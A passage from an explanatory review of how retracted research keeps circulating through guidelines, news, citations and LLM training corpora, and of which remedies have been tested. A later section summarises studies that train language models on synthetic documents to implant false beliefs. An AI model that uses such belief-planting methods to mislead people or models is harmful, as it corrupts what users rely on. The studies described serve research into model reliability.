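A guideline can cite an affected review without using the affected result. One such review pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery, and found more nausea with droperidol. Only three of those trials remain unretracted, and they show no clear difference. A 2014 American guideline cites the review but doesn't use the nausea result. However, it calls the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established, partly because of "valid meta-analyses". The review's figure for dizziness with droperidol came from eight trials,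 all of which have been retracted.

In another case, the affected result bears more directly on the advice. A 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility says that drugs such as letrozole offer no benefit over an older drug, clomiphene, and that doctors should not offer them on their own. It cites a review of four trials that found no significant difference in the number of mature egg follicles. Removing the one retracted trial reverses the direction of the difference and makes it significant, though small, at 0.2 follicles. This doesn't make the advice wrong, because patients want a pregnancy and a follicle count is only an indirect sign of whether they will get one. VITALITY offers only examples, so finding out how many of the 157 documents gave bad advice would require checking each recommendation against all its evidence.

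### News stories and the journalists who write them

News reports also keep retracted claims in circulation, because a story usually stays online after the paper it covers is retracted. Iwaniec-Thompson, Sormanen and Thelwall (2026), in *We do the best we can with the information we have*, cite an analysis that found only 8% of news stories about later-retracted Covid-19 papers carried an update about the retraction.

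In their own study, they first looked at news stories published after a retraction. They analysed 73 stories covering 21 of the retracted papers that had attracted the most attention online. Ten stories didn't acknowledge the retraction, and eight of those presented the paper as current research. The other 86% did acknowledge it, far above the 5.4% that Hsiao and Schneider found in scientific articles. But the comparison is unfair to scientists, because these were some of the most notorious retractions of recent years, 31 of the stories were about Covid-19, and many were about the retraction itself.

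Not everyone who mentioned a retraction accepted it. Some blogs in the sample described the retraction as censorship or the result of political pressure. Thirteen stories expressed distrust in science, and nine passed on the retracted paper's findings. Some of these writers knew about the retraction and still believed the claim, perhaps more firmly than before.

Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues also interviewed ten journalists in the UK and ten in Finland. None had a systematic way of finding out that a study they had covered was later retracted. They heard about retractions by chance, from social media, colleagues or Retraction Watch. One Finnish journalist, who mentions hundreds of studies a year, said checking them all would not be feasible. Freelancers are not paid for going back to old stories. Many of the general reporters were unsure what a retraction means.

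The Finnish code of conduct for journalists requires them to correct essential errors as soon as possible, and the Finnish interviewees felt a stronger duty to follow up than the British ones did. But follow-up stories were rare in both countries, and usually the most anyone did was add a note to the original story. Only one of the 20 interviewees described an automatic warning, an email from a journal platform saying that an article the journalist had read there was now retracted. The platform could send it only because the journalist had been signed in when reading the article.

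## Which remedies have been tested, and what they achieved

Scientific papers, unlike most news stories, list their sources, so anyone can find out which authors have used a retracted paper and email them about it. Researchers have run two randomised trials of such emails, and neither found much benefit. Most other remedies have had no proper test:

| Remedy | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
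| Emailing authors who cited a retracted paper | Randomised trial of 15,921 retracted articles | No measurable effect on citations |
| Emailing authors and editors of affected reviews | Randomised trial of 86 publications, all of which got emails | More replies when more authors got the email, but few corrections |
| Coverage in blogs, news and social media | Comparisons without randomisation | Conflicting |
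| Leaving retracted papers out of impact factors | Count of affected journals | About 1% affected; effect on authors unknown |
| Publisher checks of published reviews | Early count | Dozens of affected reviews found |
| Warnings in reference managers | None | Unknown |
| Screening reference lists at submission | None | Unknown |

Retraction itself still has the best record of reducing citations. The average paper loses half or more of its citations within a few years of being retracted, and nobody has convincingly shown that any of these remedies reduces them further.

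### Emailing authors who cited a retracted paper

RetractoBot, a University of Oxford program, emails authors when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested it in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, using retracted articles listed in PubMed and published since 2000. They randomly assigned 7,958 articles to a group whose citing authors would be emailed and 7,963 to a control group with no emails. In January and early February 2024, RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails, or about 31 for each article in the email group.

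The team then waited three months for papers already in press to come out, and counted new citations from 8 May 2024 to 7 May 2025. The difference in mean citation rate between the groups was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.055 to 0.041). All the sensitivity analyses planned in advance gave the same result.

DeVito and colleagues don't give a unit for this difference. If it means citations per article per year, the most favourable end of the interval is one fewer citation a year for every 18 articles. If it is on the logarithmic scale their type of statistical model uses, the interval runs from about 5% fewer citations to 4% more. Retracted papers typically get one or two citations a year, so the two readings are similar, and both rule out a large benefit. The team also reports 7,939 citations in one group and 7,943 in the other after removing outliers, but these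 are probably counts of articles, because they are so close to the article totals.

The emails did give most respondents new information. Of the 15,667 people who answered the survey question in them, 12,631 (80.6%) had been unaware of all the retractions in their email. But there was only about one answer for every 16 emails, and people surprised by a retraction may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents may also have cited the paper before it was retracted, which would not have been careless. Most of the 482 substantive comments authors sent back were positive about the project.

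The most likely reason citations didn't fall is that the emails went to people who had already cited the paper, while the trial counted new citations by anyone. Suppose a group of retracted papers would receive 100 citations next year, ten of them from authors who have cited the papers before. If the emails prevent half of those ten, the total falls only to 95. That is about the smallest drop the trial could detect, so RetractoBot might work quite well on its recipients even though the trial found no overall effect.

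The emails could have reached future citers indirectly if recipients had passed the news on. A model by LaCroix and colleagues, which Memon and colleagues describe, suggests why this may not happen much. Simulated people haven't heard of a false finding, believe it, or know it was retracted. They meet in random pairs and pass on what they have recently learned, but nobody hears about a retraction before hearing about the finding, because people rarely share news that means nothing to the listener. Telling believers about the retraction therefore doesn't directly help a doctoral student who first comes across the finding next year, perhaps in an article that still cites it approvingly.

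Oddly, a later retraction also works better in the model, because more people already know the finding and will pass on the news. That is a poor reason to delay a real retraction, since authors keep citing the paper in the meantime and doctors may act on it.

DeVito and colleagues, who ran RetractoBot, could test the explanation with data they already have. They know who received the emails and could work out who would have received them for the control articles. Comparing later citations by the two groups would show whether the emails changed the recipients' own behaviour.

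Timing may also have hidden some of the effect. The median publishing delay at medical journals is 224 days, so half of the manuscripts submitted on the day of the last emails would have come out after mid-September 2024, more than four months into the follow-up year. Citations in those manuscripts made the emails look less effective, even though the authors had already finished writing. Some authors had probably also cited articles in both groups, and an email about one article could have prompted them to check their other references, which would lower citations in the control group too.

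A longer follow-up would help with the delay. The trial plan for the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* includes a count at 24 months, which would run to May 2026. According to the project's website, the Bennett Institute will release the data with its full paper. Until then, it's fair to conclude that one round of emails to past citers doesn't noticeably reduce citations over the following year. The trial didn't measure whether the recipients stopped believing the findings.

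### Asking authors to correct reviews and guidelines

A systematic review or guideline that used a retracted trial needs correcting even if nobody cites the trial again. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested whether emailing authors would prompt corrections. They took 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials by one research group and found 88 publications that had used them as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. According to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers*, 70 of these were systematic reviews and 18 guidelines.

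Two researchers judged how far each of the 88 publications depended on the retracted trials. They thought the findings of 45 would probably change without those trials, and that the change would be substantial in 39 of the 45. Two publications had been corrected before the emails went out, which left 86.

The trial tested two choices at once, using a factorial design. One random draw decided whether the emails went to the journal's editor as well as the authors. Another decided whether they went to the contact author alone or to as many as three authors. This made four groups, and combining the groups that differed only in one choice allows a test of the other. Anyone who didn't reply got up to three emails.

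Emailing more authors produced more replies. Someone replied in 62% of cases when the emails went to up to three authors, and in 40% when they went only to the contact author. Including the editor made little difference (52% against 48%).

But replies rarely led to action, and after a year only nine publications had been corrected. According to The Publication Plan, there were one retraction and eight warnings, and only four of these announcements were directly linked to the publication concerned, so a reader could still miss the others. Neither the extra authors nor the editor made a correction more likely, although with only nine corrections the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

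About 80% of the authors who replied were unsure what to do or did not intend to amend their work. Some said the publication was too old, or that they had no time to redo the analysis. Others said that removing one trial wouldn't change the result. That can be true, since about four-fifths of the meta-analyses in the VITALITY study kept their direction and significance without the retracted trials. But publications whose findings would probably change were no more likely to be corrected than the others, so unchanged results can't be the only reason authors left their work uncorrected.

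Because every publication got at least one email, the trial can't show how many would have been corrected without any. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a figure of 5% for systematic reviews corrected after a retraction. The trial's figure was about 10%, so the emails may have helped a little, but the two samples are too different for a firm comparison. Avenell and colleagues conclude that emails are not enough, and want journals to mark affected publications until the authors have resolved the problem.

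Cochrane has adopted a similar approach for its more than 9,500 reviews. When a review includes a retracted study, Cochrane adds a warning to the review and asks its authors to revise it. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026) reports that the first check under a new system found dozens of affected reviews.

Cochrane gives review authors a flowchart for judging how much a retracted study matters, for use only if their review included the study's data. If they only mentioned the study in the introduction or discussion, they should delete the reference and the accompanying text at the next update. If the retraction meaningfully affects the review's conclusions, Cochrane decides whether to retract the whole review. Cochrane is building a system to alert authors when a journal retracts a study they included.

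This approach should do better than Avenell's emails because it doesn't depend on busy authors volunteering a correction, the step at which the emails mostly failed. But Cochrane announced it only in June 2026, and the number of reviews it found doesn't show how many will be corrected, or how soon. Cochrane also recommends checking the trustworthiness of included studies that haven't been retracted, and reporting to the journal any that look suspect.

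### Blogs, news and social media

A retraction notice is usually short and dry, while a blog post can explain what went wrong and may reach people who would never look for the notice. In *Too official to be effective*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied how unofficial channels like blogs affect the continued use of retracted articles. They used a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than the researchers decide which cases are exposed to something, ideally in a way that resembles chance.

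The main difficulty is that blog coverage of retractions may not be close to random. Bloggers tend to choose scandals, and news of a scandal also spreads through conferences and private emails, so citations might have fallen without the blog post. A blog may also cover a retraction because the paper was already famous. The comparison works only if the reason for the coverage was unrelated to how notorious the paper was or how quickly researchers were abandoning it.

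Another study found no sign that publicity reduces citations. In *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) started with 15,461 articles published between 2012 and 2021 and later retracted individually rather than in bulk. They selected those with the most attention after retraction, meaning at least four news stories, three blog posts or four posts on X. They matched each one with three retracted articles that got no such attention and were similar in field, age, journal, author standing and time to retraction.

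For blogs and X, the change in citations after retraction did not differ significantly between heavily covered articles and those without coverage. For news, citations of the heavily covered articles rose, and their ratio of citations after retraction to citations before it was about 1.9 times that of the articles without coverage.

Blog coverage could prevent more than a quarter of citations without this study detecting it. Only 193 articles had enough blog posts to qualify, and the published standard error implies a confidence interval from about 29% fewer citations to 54% more.

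The rise after news coverage is also hard to interpret. Even before retraction, the heavily covered articles had about 3.4 times as many citations as their matches, so the groups differed despite the matching. Citations to both groups had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more credible, but a prominent article may keep gaining citations for longer than an obscure one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of the extra citations criticised the articles or discussed the retraction, while others came from authors who hadn't heard about it. They didn't read the citing passages, so they don't know how many there were of each.

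Alabrese (2022) found in *Bad Science* that retracted articles that had been popular in the media lose a lot of citations. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, but they looked at media coverage after retraction, while Alabrese looked at coverage when the articles were published. A paper that made headlines at publication has many readers who might care about its retraction, whether or not any newspaper reports it.

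Memon and colleagues found that, among 3,271 retracted papers, each additional citation before retraction was associated with about 0.2 more online mentions in the year around the retraction, after adjusting for factors such as the journal's rank and the reason for the retraction. Since well-known papers both get more publicity and lose more citations, it is hard to tell from such data whether the publicity causes the loss.

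A randomised trial could test fairly cheaply whether blog coverage of a retraction affects how often the paper is cited afterwards. Journals retract far more papers than any blog can cover, so a site such as Retraction Watch could pair similar retractions, choose one from each pair at random to write about, and compare citations two years later.

Publicity might be more useful before a retraction. Zheng and colleagues found that journals were quicker to retract articles that had received a lot of attention in the news or on X. This may be partly because honest mistakes accounted for 61% of the retractions with heavy news coverage but only 32% of those with none. Journals retract honest mistakes faster anyway, after 783 days on average, compared with 1,142 for falsification and manipulation. If attention does speed up retractions, it would reduce the number of citations papers receive before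 they are retracted.

### Warnings while an author is writing

Reference managers can warn authors about a retraction while they are still deciding what to cite, whereas an email about an old citation arrives after the paper is finished. EndNote and Zotero, two popular reference managers, compare the references in an author's library with the Retraction Watch Database and flag any that match. The author can then remove the reference, look for another source, or keep the reference and mention the retraction.

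This should help with some of the main causes of post-retraction citation. It can reach an author who saved a PDF before the retraction, as long as the reference is in the program. It can also reach a newcomer to a field who has never cited the paper, whom RetractoBot would miss. Software can also keep checking whether each paper still stands. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report about the Asemi trials pointed out that even people who read everything they cite are unlikely to do this themselves.

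The alert can also fail to appear, as EndNote's did for the Malafaia papers, and an author who sees no warning may assume the papers are sound. Authors who type references by hand or paste them from another article get no warning.

DeVito and colleagues suggest that these alerts may already be reducing citations of retracted papers. If so, RetractoBot's control group would have benefited too, leaving fewer citations for the emails to prevent. Nobody has measured the alerts' effect. A software company could measure it by turning on the alerts for a random half of its users and comparing how often each half cites retracted papers. Withholding the warnings for long would be hard to justify, but a company introducing them for the first time could do so in stages.

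Authors without such software can check by hand. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, a study of Covid-19 retractions, suggests clicking the Crossmark button, which some publishers add to articles to show their current status, or looking papers up in the Retraction Watch Database. It also recommends that readers check whether journals have retracted any of an article's references since it was published. Few people are likely to check a whole reference list this way.

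Librarians can help systematic review teams find retracted studies. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* notes that librarians know how to design searches that identify retracted research, and that reviews tend to be more reproducible when a librarian helps. It adds that review teams often underuse them.

### Screening by publishers

Journals could check every manuscript, whatever software its authors use. The ICMJE recommends that editors routinely look for citations of retracted papers in manuscripts. A program would extract the reference list, find each paper's identifier and compare it with a list of retractions. The editor would then ask the authors to remove or justify each match.

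Zheng and colleagues recommend building such checks into the systems publishers already use to format references, and say the Retraction Watch data available through Crossref make this technically feasible. But many publishers have not screened reference lists systematically, and many editors don't ask authors to justify citing a retracted paper.

Screening is the remedy most likely to make a large difference, because it doesn't depend on authors' habits. A question from the editor reaches even authors who cite papers without opening them and so would miss a better label. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, retracted papers averaged 6.2 citations from the year after retraction onwards, and most of the citing manuscripts were probably submitted after the notice came out. Journals could have caught those manuscripts by checking them at submission. A second check just before publication would catch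 some papers retracted during review.

Nobody has published a measurement of how many citations of retracted papers screening prevents. Publishers could measure this without a randomised trial by introducing screening at different journals in different months. Citations of retracted papers should then fall at each journal soon after screening starts there, and a larger share of the remaining citations should mention the retraction. If the total fell but that share did not rise, editors might be letting unexplained citations through, or the software might be missing retractions.

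Screening checks only the papers in the reference list, so even with better software for matching references, it would not have caught the error when the dust researchers took the omega-3 claim from a review. To find such cases, a journal would have to check whether each reference relied on retracted work, and then whether the author was using the affected part.

Similar software can list published articles that cite retracted papers. This is useful for deciding which articles to examine first, but a poor basis for judging any one of them. At the rate Mohasel Arjomandi found, someone investigating every paper with one retracted reference would have had to examine about 370 to find one that a journal went on to retract within 33 months. Many of the others might need a sentence corrected, but a list of references can't show which.

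Finding the affected references also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes them. Retraction Watch reports that a study led by Haohan Shi of Northwestern University examined nearly 1,200 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers and found that these citations tend to stay for years. Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia page, so removing a reference there should be much easier than correcting a journal article.

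### Impact factors

Clarivate publishes an impact factor for each journal every year. It counts that year's citations of everything the journal published in the previous two years, then divides by the number of articles and reviews published in those two years. Until recently, the count included citations of retracted papers, so a paper could still raise a journal's impact factor after the journal had retracted it.

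Starting with the figures for 2024, citations to or from retracted papers no longer count, according to Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide 2025* (2025). The retracted papers themselves still count as part of the journal's output. According to CityU Library's *Journal Citation Reports 2025 Is Now Out*, the rule covers retractions available as of 31 December, and the excluded citations remain visible with a label.

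Suppose a journal published 100 articles in 2022 and 2023 and received 300 citations of them in 2024. By the end of 2024 it has retracted two of the articles, which account for 20 of those citations. Another five citations of its sound articles come from papers that other journals have retracted. Its impact factor changes as follows:

- Under the old rule: 300 ÷ 100 = 3.00
- Under the new rule: (300 − 20 − 5) ÷ 100 = 2.75
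- If the two retracted articles were also left out of the total: 275 ÷ 98 = 2.81

Keeping retracted articles in a journal's article count slightly lowers its impact factor. According to Chemistry World's *Clarivate to exclude retracted content when calculating impact factor*, Clarivate still counts them for transparency and accountability, and wants to "pre-emptively guard" the measure against distortion.

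The effect has been small so far, partly because many papers are already too old to count towards the impact factor when journals retract them. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2025) that the rule affected 1% of journals, none of which lost its impact factor as a result. The 20 journals that did lose theirs that year had cited themselves excessively or taken part in citation stacking, in which journals boost one another's figures.

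The rule protects the measure, but there is little reason to expect it to change what authors cite. An author who cites a retracted paper loses nothing, and neither does the journal that publishes the citation. Only the journal that published the retracted paper loses anything, and only once it has retracted it. This could make an editor slightly more reluctant to retract a recent, heavily cited paper, although nobody has tested whether it does.

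## What a language model learns from a corpus that contains retracted papers

The remedies tried so far target authors, editors and publishers, and don't affect text that an AI developer has already copied into a training corpus. A model's answer about a retracted finding depends on what that corpus contains about it and on how models learn from conflicting texts.

### How papers get into a corpus

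Most AI companies don't publish their training data. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) reviewed what developers had disclosed. They found that OpenAI had not given even the size of GPT-4's corpus, and they knew "next to nothing" about Claude's. Outsiders can't check whether these companies remove retracted papers, so the evidence comes from publicly released corpora.

One of these is Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI. It has about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from web pages, and includes 38.8 million scientific papers. A project called S2ORC extracted the text of these open-access papers from their PDFs. A second project, peS2o, cleaned that text for training language models, and Dolma includes the cleaned text "as-is".

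The filters mostly concern the form of the text. *S2ORC* (2019) lists four grounds for dropping a paper: no title, no authors, fewer than 100 characters of text, or a main language other than English. Dolma's builders checked the language again and removed documents that repeated the same string more than 100 times. Neither set of filters includes a check for retractions. peS2o has its own filters, which could include one, but Soldaini and colleagues don't mention it.

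At the older rate of four retractions per 10,000 papers, Dolma would contain roughly 15,500 papers that journals retracted before or after the corpus was compiled. The Web of Science rate of about 12 per 10,000 gives 46,000, which is surely too high because it would be about three-quarters of all the papers ever retracted. Papers supply 2.3% of Dolma's tokens, so 15,500 retracted papers of ordinary length would supply only about one token in 110,000.

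The institute's next corpus, Dolma 3, relies much more on academic text. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on it, the developers replaced peS2o with PDFs that they collected themselves, mainly from academic sites and repositories. These supply 13.6% of the training text. The developers narrowed the collection down in several steps:

| Step | PDFs left |
|---|---|
| Collecting PDFs from the web | 238 million |
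| Extracting the text, and dropping spam and documents not in English | 160 million |
| Removing near-duplicates | 156 million |
| Removing documents with sensitive personal information | 148 million |
| Removing documents with too many tables or numbers, and remaining non-English ones | 108 million |

None of these steps deals with retraction, and cost doesn't seem to be the reason. The developers had a language model read the first page of every document to find personal information, and they could have asked it whether the page carried a retraction mark. To catch unmarked copies, they would also have had to match documents against the Retraction Watch Database.

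Unmarked copies are probably common in this collection. The institute's software doesn't bypass paywalls, so when a journal charges for access, the software can find only free copies elsewhere, such as in university repositories. Publishers can't mark those copies as retracted.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) took great care over the legal status of their papers. Their corpus contains only public domain or openly licensed text, including papers from peS2o, PubMed Central and the preprint server arXiv. They left out OpenAlex because they couldn't trust its licence information. They also warn that some licences may have changed since they collected the text in late 2024. Information about retractions goes out of date in the same way.

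### How the retraction mark gets lost

The simplest reason a corpus lacks a retraction notice is that the paper was copied before it was retracted. A copy of the rainfall paper made in the six months before its retraction contains no warning, whether it is in a corpus or is a researcher's saved PDF.

The parts of a corpus can also differ in age. The text in Dolma 3 comes from several dates:

| Part of the corpus | Latest content | Share of training text |
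|---|---|---|
| Web pages | December 2024 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | December 2024 | 13.6% |
| Web pages about mathematics | September 2024 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | April 2023 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | March 2023 | 0.04% |

If an author withdrew a preprint in early 2024, the arXiv part of this corpus still has the text from before the withdrawal, but a web page from later that year may mention the withdrawal. A model's official training cut-off is therefore only the latest date at which the model could have learned of a retraction.

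Text collected after a retraction can lose its retraction label during cleaning. Dolma's builders used a rule designed to remove web page paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. This gets rid of menus and buttons, but it would also remove a banner reading "RETRACTED ARTICLE". They also deleted any paragraph that exactly repeated one they already had. If thousands of journal pages carry the sentence "This article has been retracted.", the corpus would keep it on only one of them.

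Data cleaning can also remove the separate retraction notice. Dolma drops web pages with fewer than 50 words, and some notices are shorter than that. S2ORC drops items without authors, which could exclude notices signed only by the publisher. Notices from mass retractions may be especially likely to be lost, because a publisher that retracts thousands of papers at once may use almost the same wording in every notice. Software that removes near-duplicates could then keep one notice and discard the rest, although each names a different paper.

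Deduplication can determine whether a corpus keeps the marked or the unmarked copy of a retracted paper. In Dolma 3, PDFs that are at least 75% similar count as duplicates, and adding a retraction watermark and header changes far less than a quarter of the text. Nothing in the procedure favours the marked copy. For web pages, the developers keep the copy they collected most recently. This keeps the marked version if they collected the publisher's updated page last, but an old, unmarked copy on another site would replace it if the crawler visited that site a week later.

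It is harder to predict whether a retraction watermark will appear in the training text. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that turned the PDFs for Dolma 3 into text. The program gives a language model an image of each page, along with the text and positions stored in the file, and asks for clean text in natural reading order. A large "RETRACTED" printed diagonally across the page has no natural place in that order, so the program might insert it somewhere or leave it out.

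These losses are inferred from the cleaning rules. Dolma is public, so anyone could measure them by looking up a sample of retracted papers and checking which copies and notices survived.

The title prefix that NISO recommends is more likely to survive, because it is part of the text. But developers usually split long documents into pieces for training, and only the first piece would contain the prefix. The retraction notice, if it survives, is a separate document. The developers of Dolma 3 removed web addresses from the PDFs, so the notice's link to the paper may also be gone, and a model would then have to connect the two by title or subject.

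Some notices also contain very little information. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 preprints that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, apparently because of critical errors. The withdrawal comments were typically short and often didn't identify the error. Screening the comments with language models left 2,190 cases. A model can't learn which of a paper's claims was wrong if the comment mentions only "some mistakes".

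### One acknowledging paper in 78

A model also learns about a retracted paper from the articles that cite it. The averages in Hsiao and Schneider's study give a rough idea of how many of those articles mention the retraction. They found 9,405 cases in which an open-access article cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and 422 of these acknowledged the retraction, or 4.49%. (This is lower than their 5.4% because it counts each citing article once, however often it mentions the paper.) So for an average retracted paper:

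- Citing papers from before, during and after the year of the retraction: 12.86 + 2.74 + 6.20 = 21.80
- Citing papers that acknowledge the retraction: 6.20 × 4.49% = 0.28
- Ratio: 21.80 ÷ 0.28 = 78

About one citing paper in 78 would tell a reader, or a model, about the retraction.

The calculation assumes that open-access articles acknowledge retractions as often as other articles do, and that the corpus contains the same proportion of early and late citing papers. It also assumes that no article from the year of the retraction mentions it. If those articles mentioned it as often as later articles do, the ratio would be one in 54. If Hsiao and Schneider's search also missed half of all acknowledgements, it would be about one in 27. But a corpus collected soon after the retraction would contain almost no acknowledgements.

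The open-access articles allow a check that doesn't combine two samples. Across all years, they contain 30,283 pairs of a citing article and a retracted paper. Of these, 422 acknowledge the retraction, or about one in 72, which is close to the first result.

If citing papers acknowledge the retraction an average of only 0.28 times per retracted paper, at most 28% of retracted papers can have even one acknowledgement. For at least 72%, no citing paper mentions the retraction. The true share is probably higher, because acknowledgements are concentrated among papers involved in scandals.

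For an average retracted paper, the journal's own notice, if it stays in the corpus, adds more than three times as many mentions of the retraction as all the citing papers combined. Among the notice, the retracted paper and the papers that cite it, about one document in 19 would then mention the retraction. If cleaning removes the notice, the share falls back to about one in 80.

Citing works acknowledge famous retractions much more often. Suelzer and colleagues examined works that cite Wakefield's vaccine paper and found that 43% acknowledged its partial or full retraction, more than 30 times the average share. Wakefield's paper also received far more citations after its retraction than most retracted papers, and newspapers, blogs and Wikipedia have covered the case for years, so a corpus would contain thousands of texts that connect the claim with its retraction.

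These ratios describe the text, not the probability that a model will give a wrong answer. A model learns less about a finding from a passing citation in a list of six references than from a page of discussion. Experiments are needed to measure what models learn from the text.

### What models learn from false text

To study this, researchers can choose a false claim and have a language model write many documents that take it for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and commentary. They then train another model on the documents and ask it questions. In this research, a model "believes" the claim if its answers treat it as true, ideally even when the user objects.

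*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models, each on one false fact, using 10,000 documents per fact and showing the model each document once. It also tested a method that used only 200 to 500 documents per fact. Each of these documents began by stating the fact, and the model was trained to continue accordingly, so that it would later accept facts stated the same way in a prompt. This worked better than stating the false fact to the original model, but the belief didn't last when a user kept objecting.

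The two methods differ in more than the number of documents, so the comparison doesn't show that 500 are too few. Still, 10,000 is far more than the 22 papers that cite an average retracted paper. A model may learn many obscure retracted claims too poorly to repeat them from memory, or not learn them at all.

On the other hand, a model may need fewer documents to learn a retracted claim than to learn a fact that contradicts what it has already learned. There was no sound study comparable to the omega-3 trial, so a corpus would contain little that contradicts the trial's claim. It would contain even less that contradicts claims about an invented disease. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) mentions "bixonimania", a disease that scientists made up and that AI systems went on to describe as real.

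Paul and colleagues also found more direct evidence that models learn retracted claims. To test methods of removing knowledge from a model, they searched Dolma for papers that journals had retracted after 2024. They extracted 141 claims from 91 of these papers and turned them into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and reasoning questions. The seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave answers that exactly matched the papers' claims on 85% to 88% of the questions.

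That figure is too high to use as an estimate, because Paul and colleagues had used the same model to screen the questions and had discarded claims with too few passing questions. Meta's Llama 3, which they didn't use for screening, scored 76% to 85%. This is better evidence, but questions that one model can answer are likely to be easy for another, and some could be answered by guessing.

To check that Olmo 3 was remembering and not guessing, Paul and colleagues compared questions based on Dolma papers, both retracted and sound, with questions based on papers from 2025, which are too recent to be in Dolma. The probability the model assigned to the text, converted from their logarithmic scale, was typically about 79% per token for the Dolma material and 2% for the new papers. The screening probably accounts for part of this gap. Olmo 3's developers had also replaced Dolma's papers with their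 own collection of PDFs, so finding a paper in Dolma doesn't prove that Olmo 3 learned from it, although most of the same papers are probably in both.

How much a model believes a false claim also depends on how the documents present it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared models trained on different versions of the same false documents, which Claude had revised to change particular features. Models believed the claims much more strongly when the documents agreed more closely with the same invented background and restated it more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, mainly on a test that used technical wording.

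Papers that cite retracted work are likely to meet both conditions that strengthened belief. Most cite the retracted paper positively, and many restate its finding in a single plain sentence. The few texts that mention the retraction may describe it in many different ways, and some don't repeat the finding at all.

The same experiments suggest that who makes a claim has little influence on whether a model believes it, since changing the people and institutions in the documents had little effect. *Believe It or Not* also cites earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), which suggests that models may learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable. Both findings can hold if a model learns to use signs of reliability only when they help it predict other text. But discounting unreliable-looking sources would do little about retracted papers, because most of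 them look like sound papers, with the same format and technical language, and they often come from the same journals.

A label such as "this finding has been retracted" might work better than a clue about the source, but training on a retraction notice doesn't directly lower the probability the model gives the same claim in other documents. The model learns to predict the text of the notice, which usually repeats the paper's title, and the title may state the claim. The label helps only if the model applies it when a user asks whether omega-3 is good for COPD without mentioning the trial or the journal.

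The experiment that put facts at the start of each document showed that training can make a model's answers depend on a marker. But the marker was also in the prompt when the model answered, and a user who asks about omega-3 doesn't include the word "retracted" in the question.

### Five predictions

The evidence on citations and on training leads to five predictions about AI systems:

1. Models know the claims of retracted papers better than they know about the retractions. Most texts that repeat a claim don't mention its retraction, and for most retracted papers no citing article does. This applies only to claims that a model has learned in the first place, so a fair test would ask about both the claim and the retraction of the same papers. The prediction would be wrong if models recognised most of the retractions whose claims they could state.

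2. Models recognise famous retractions more often than obscure ones. The best predictor should be the number of texts that connect the paper with its retraction, and not how often authors have cited it. The visfatin paper is a useful test case, because authors kept citing it heavily but rarely mentioned its retraction. A model could recognise famous retractions more often and still miss most of them. In a test by Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, three models wrongly classed over 80% of 161 high-profile retracted papers as not retracted.

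3. Without retrieval, a model can't know about a retraction that came after its training cut-off. It might still guess correctly, for instance because critics had already attacked the paper or the author had lost other papers. Testers can separate guessing from knowledge by including similar papers that no journal has retracted. If a model flags both groups equally often, it is only reacting to suspicious features.

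4. Deleting retracted papers from a corpus leaves second-hand copies of their claims. An average retracted paper leaves about 22 citing papers behind. Even deleting every paper that cites the omega-3 trial would leave the later works that took the claim from a review. The effect of deletion should be largest for obscure papers that few authors discussed. Deletion could even do harm if it removes marked copies and notices while the citing papers stay.

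5. Access to information about retractions helps only if the system consults it when it writes an answer. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that an AI system can't give retracted evidence less weight if the text it is working from doesn't include the retraction. A connection to the Retraction Watch Database doesn't solve this by itself, just as EndNote's alert didn't help when the warning was in a field it didn't check. Researchers could test the prediction by giving the same system the information in three ways: already in the prompt, available on request, or not at all. If the second arrangement worked as well as the first even when the system made no request, the prediction would be wrong.

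The third prediction is almost certain because it follows from how training works. The fourth is nearly as certain if taken only as a claim about the text, but it is unclear how much the remaining copies affect a model's answers. The first two depend on how models weigh conflicting documents, and the fifth depends on how developers build their products.

### Where models differ from human authors

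Comparing models with authors who cite retracted papers is useful because models learn from what those authors write, but their errors have different causes. An author may never have read the paper or its retraction notice, whereas a model may have processed both, along with the citing articles, and still fail to connect them. Showing authors the notice might solve much of the human problem, but a model may need the connection stated explicitly.

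Order also matters less for a model than for a person. People in the dead-fish experiment didn't fully revise their first impression after a correction. Developers usually shuffle a corpus before training, so a model may process the retraction notice before the paper. If the model still repeats the claim, the imbalance between text that repeats it and text that corrects it is a more likely explanation than a first impression.

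Authors and models also seem to respond differently to prestige. Woo and Walsh's results suggest that authors who cite outside their own field rely on the names of famous journals. In *Believe It or Not*, the institutions named in the documents made little difference. If that holds for ordinary training, a claim on a nutrition shop's website could influence a model about as much as the same claim in a medical journal.

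Researchers gradually stop citing retracted papers, partly because they move on to newer work, but a corpus keeps the old articles, including their citations from before the retraction. Adding newer text only slowly raises the share of citations that mention the retraction, because most new citations don't mention it either. Chauhan warns that papers written by AI systems could repeat unreliable findings and then become training text for later models.

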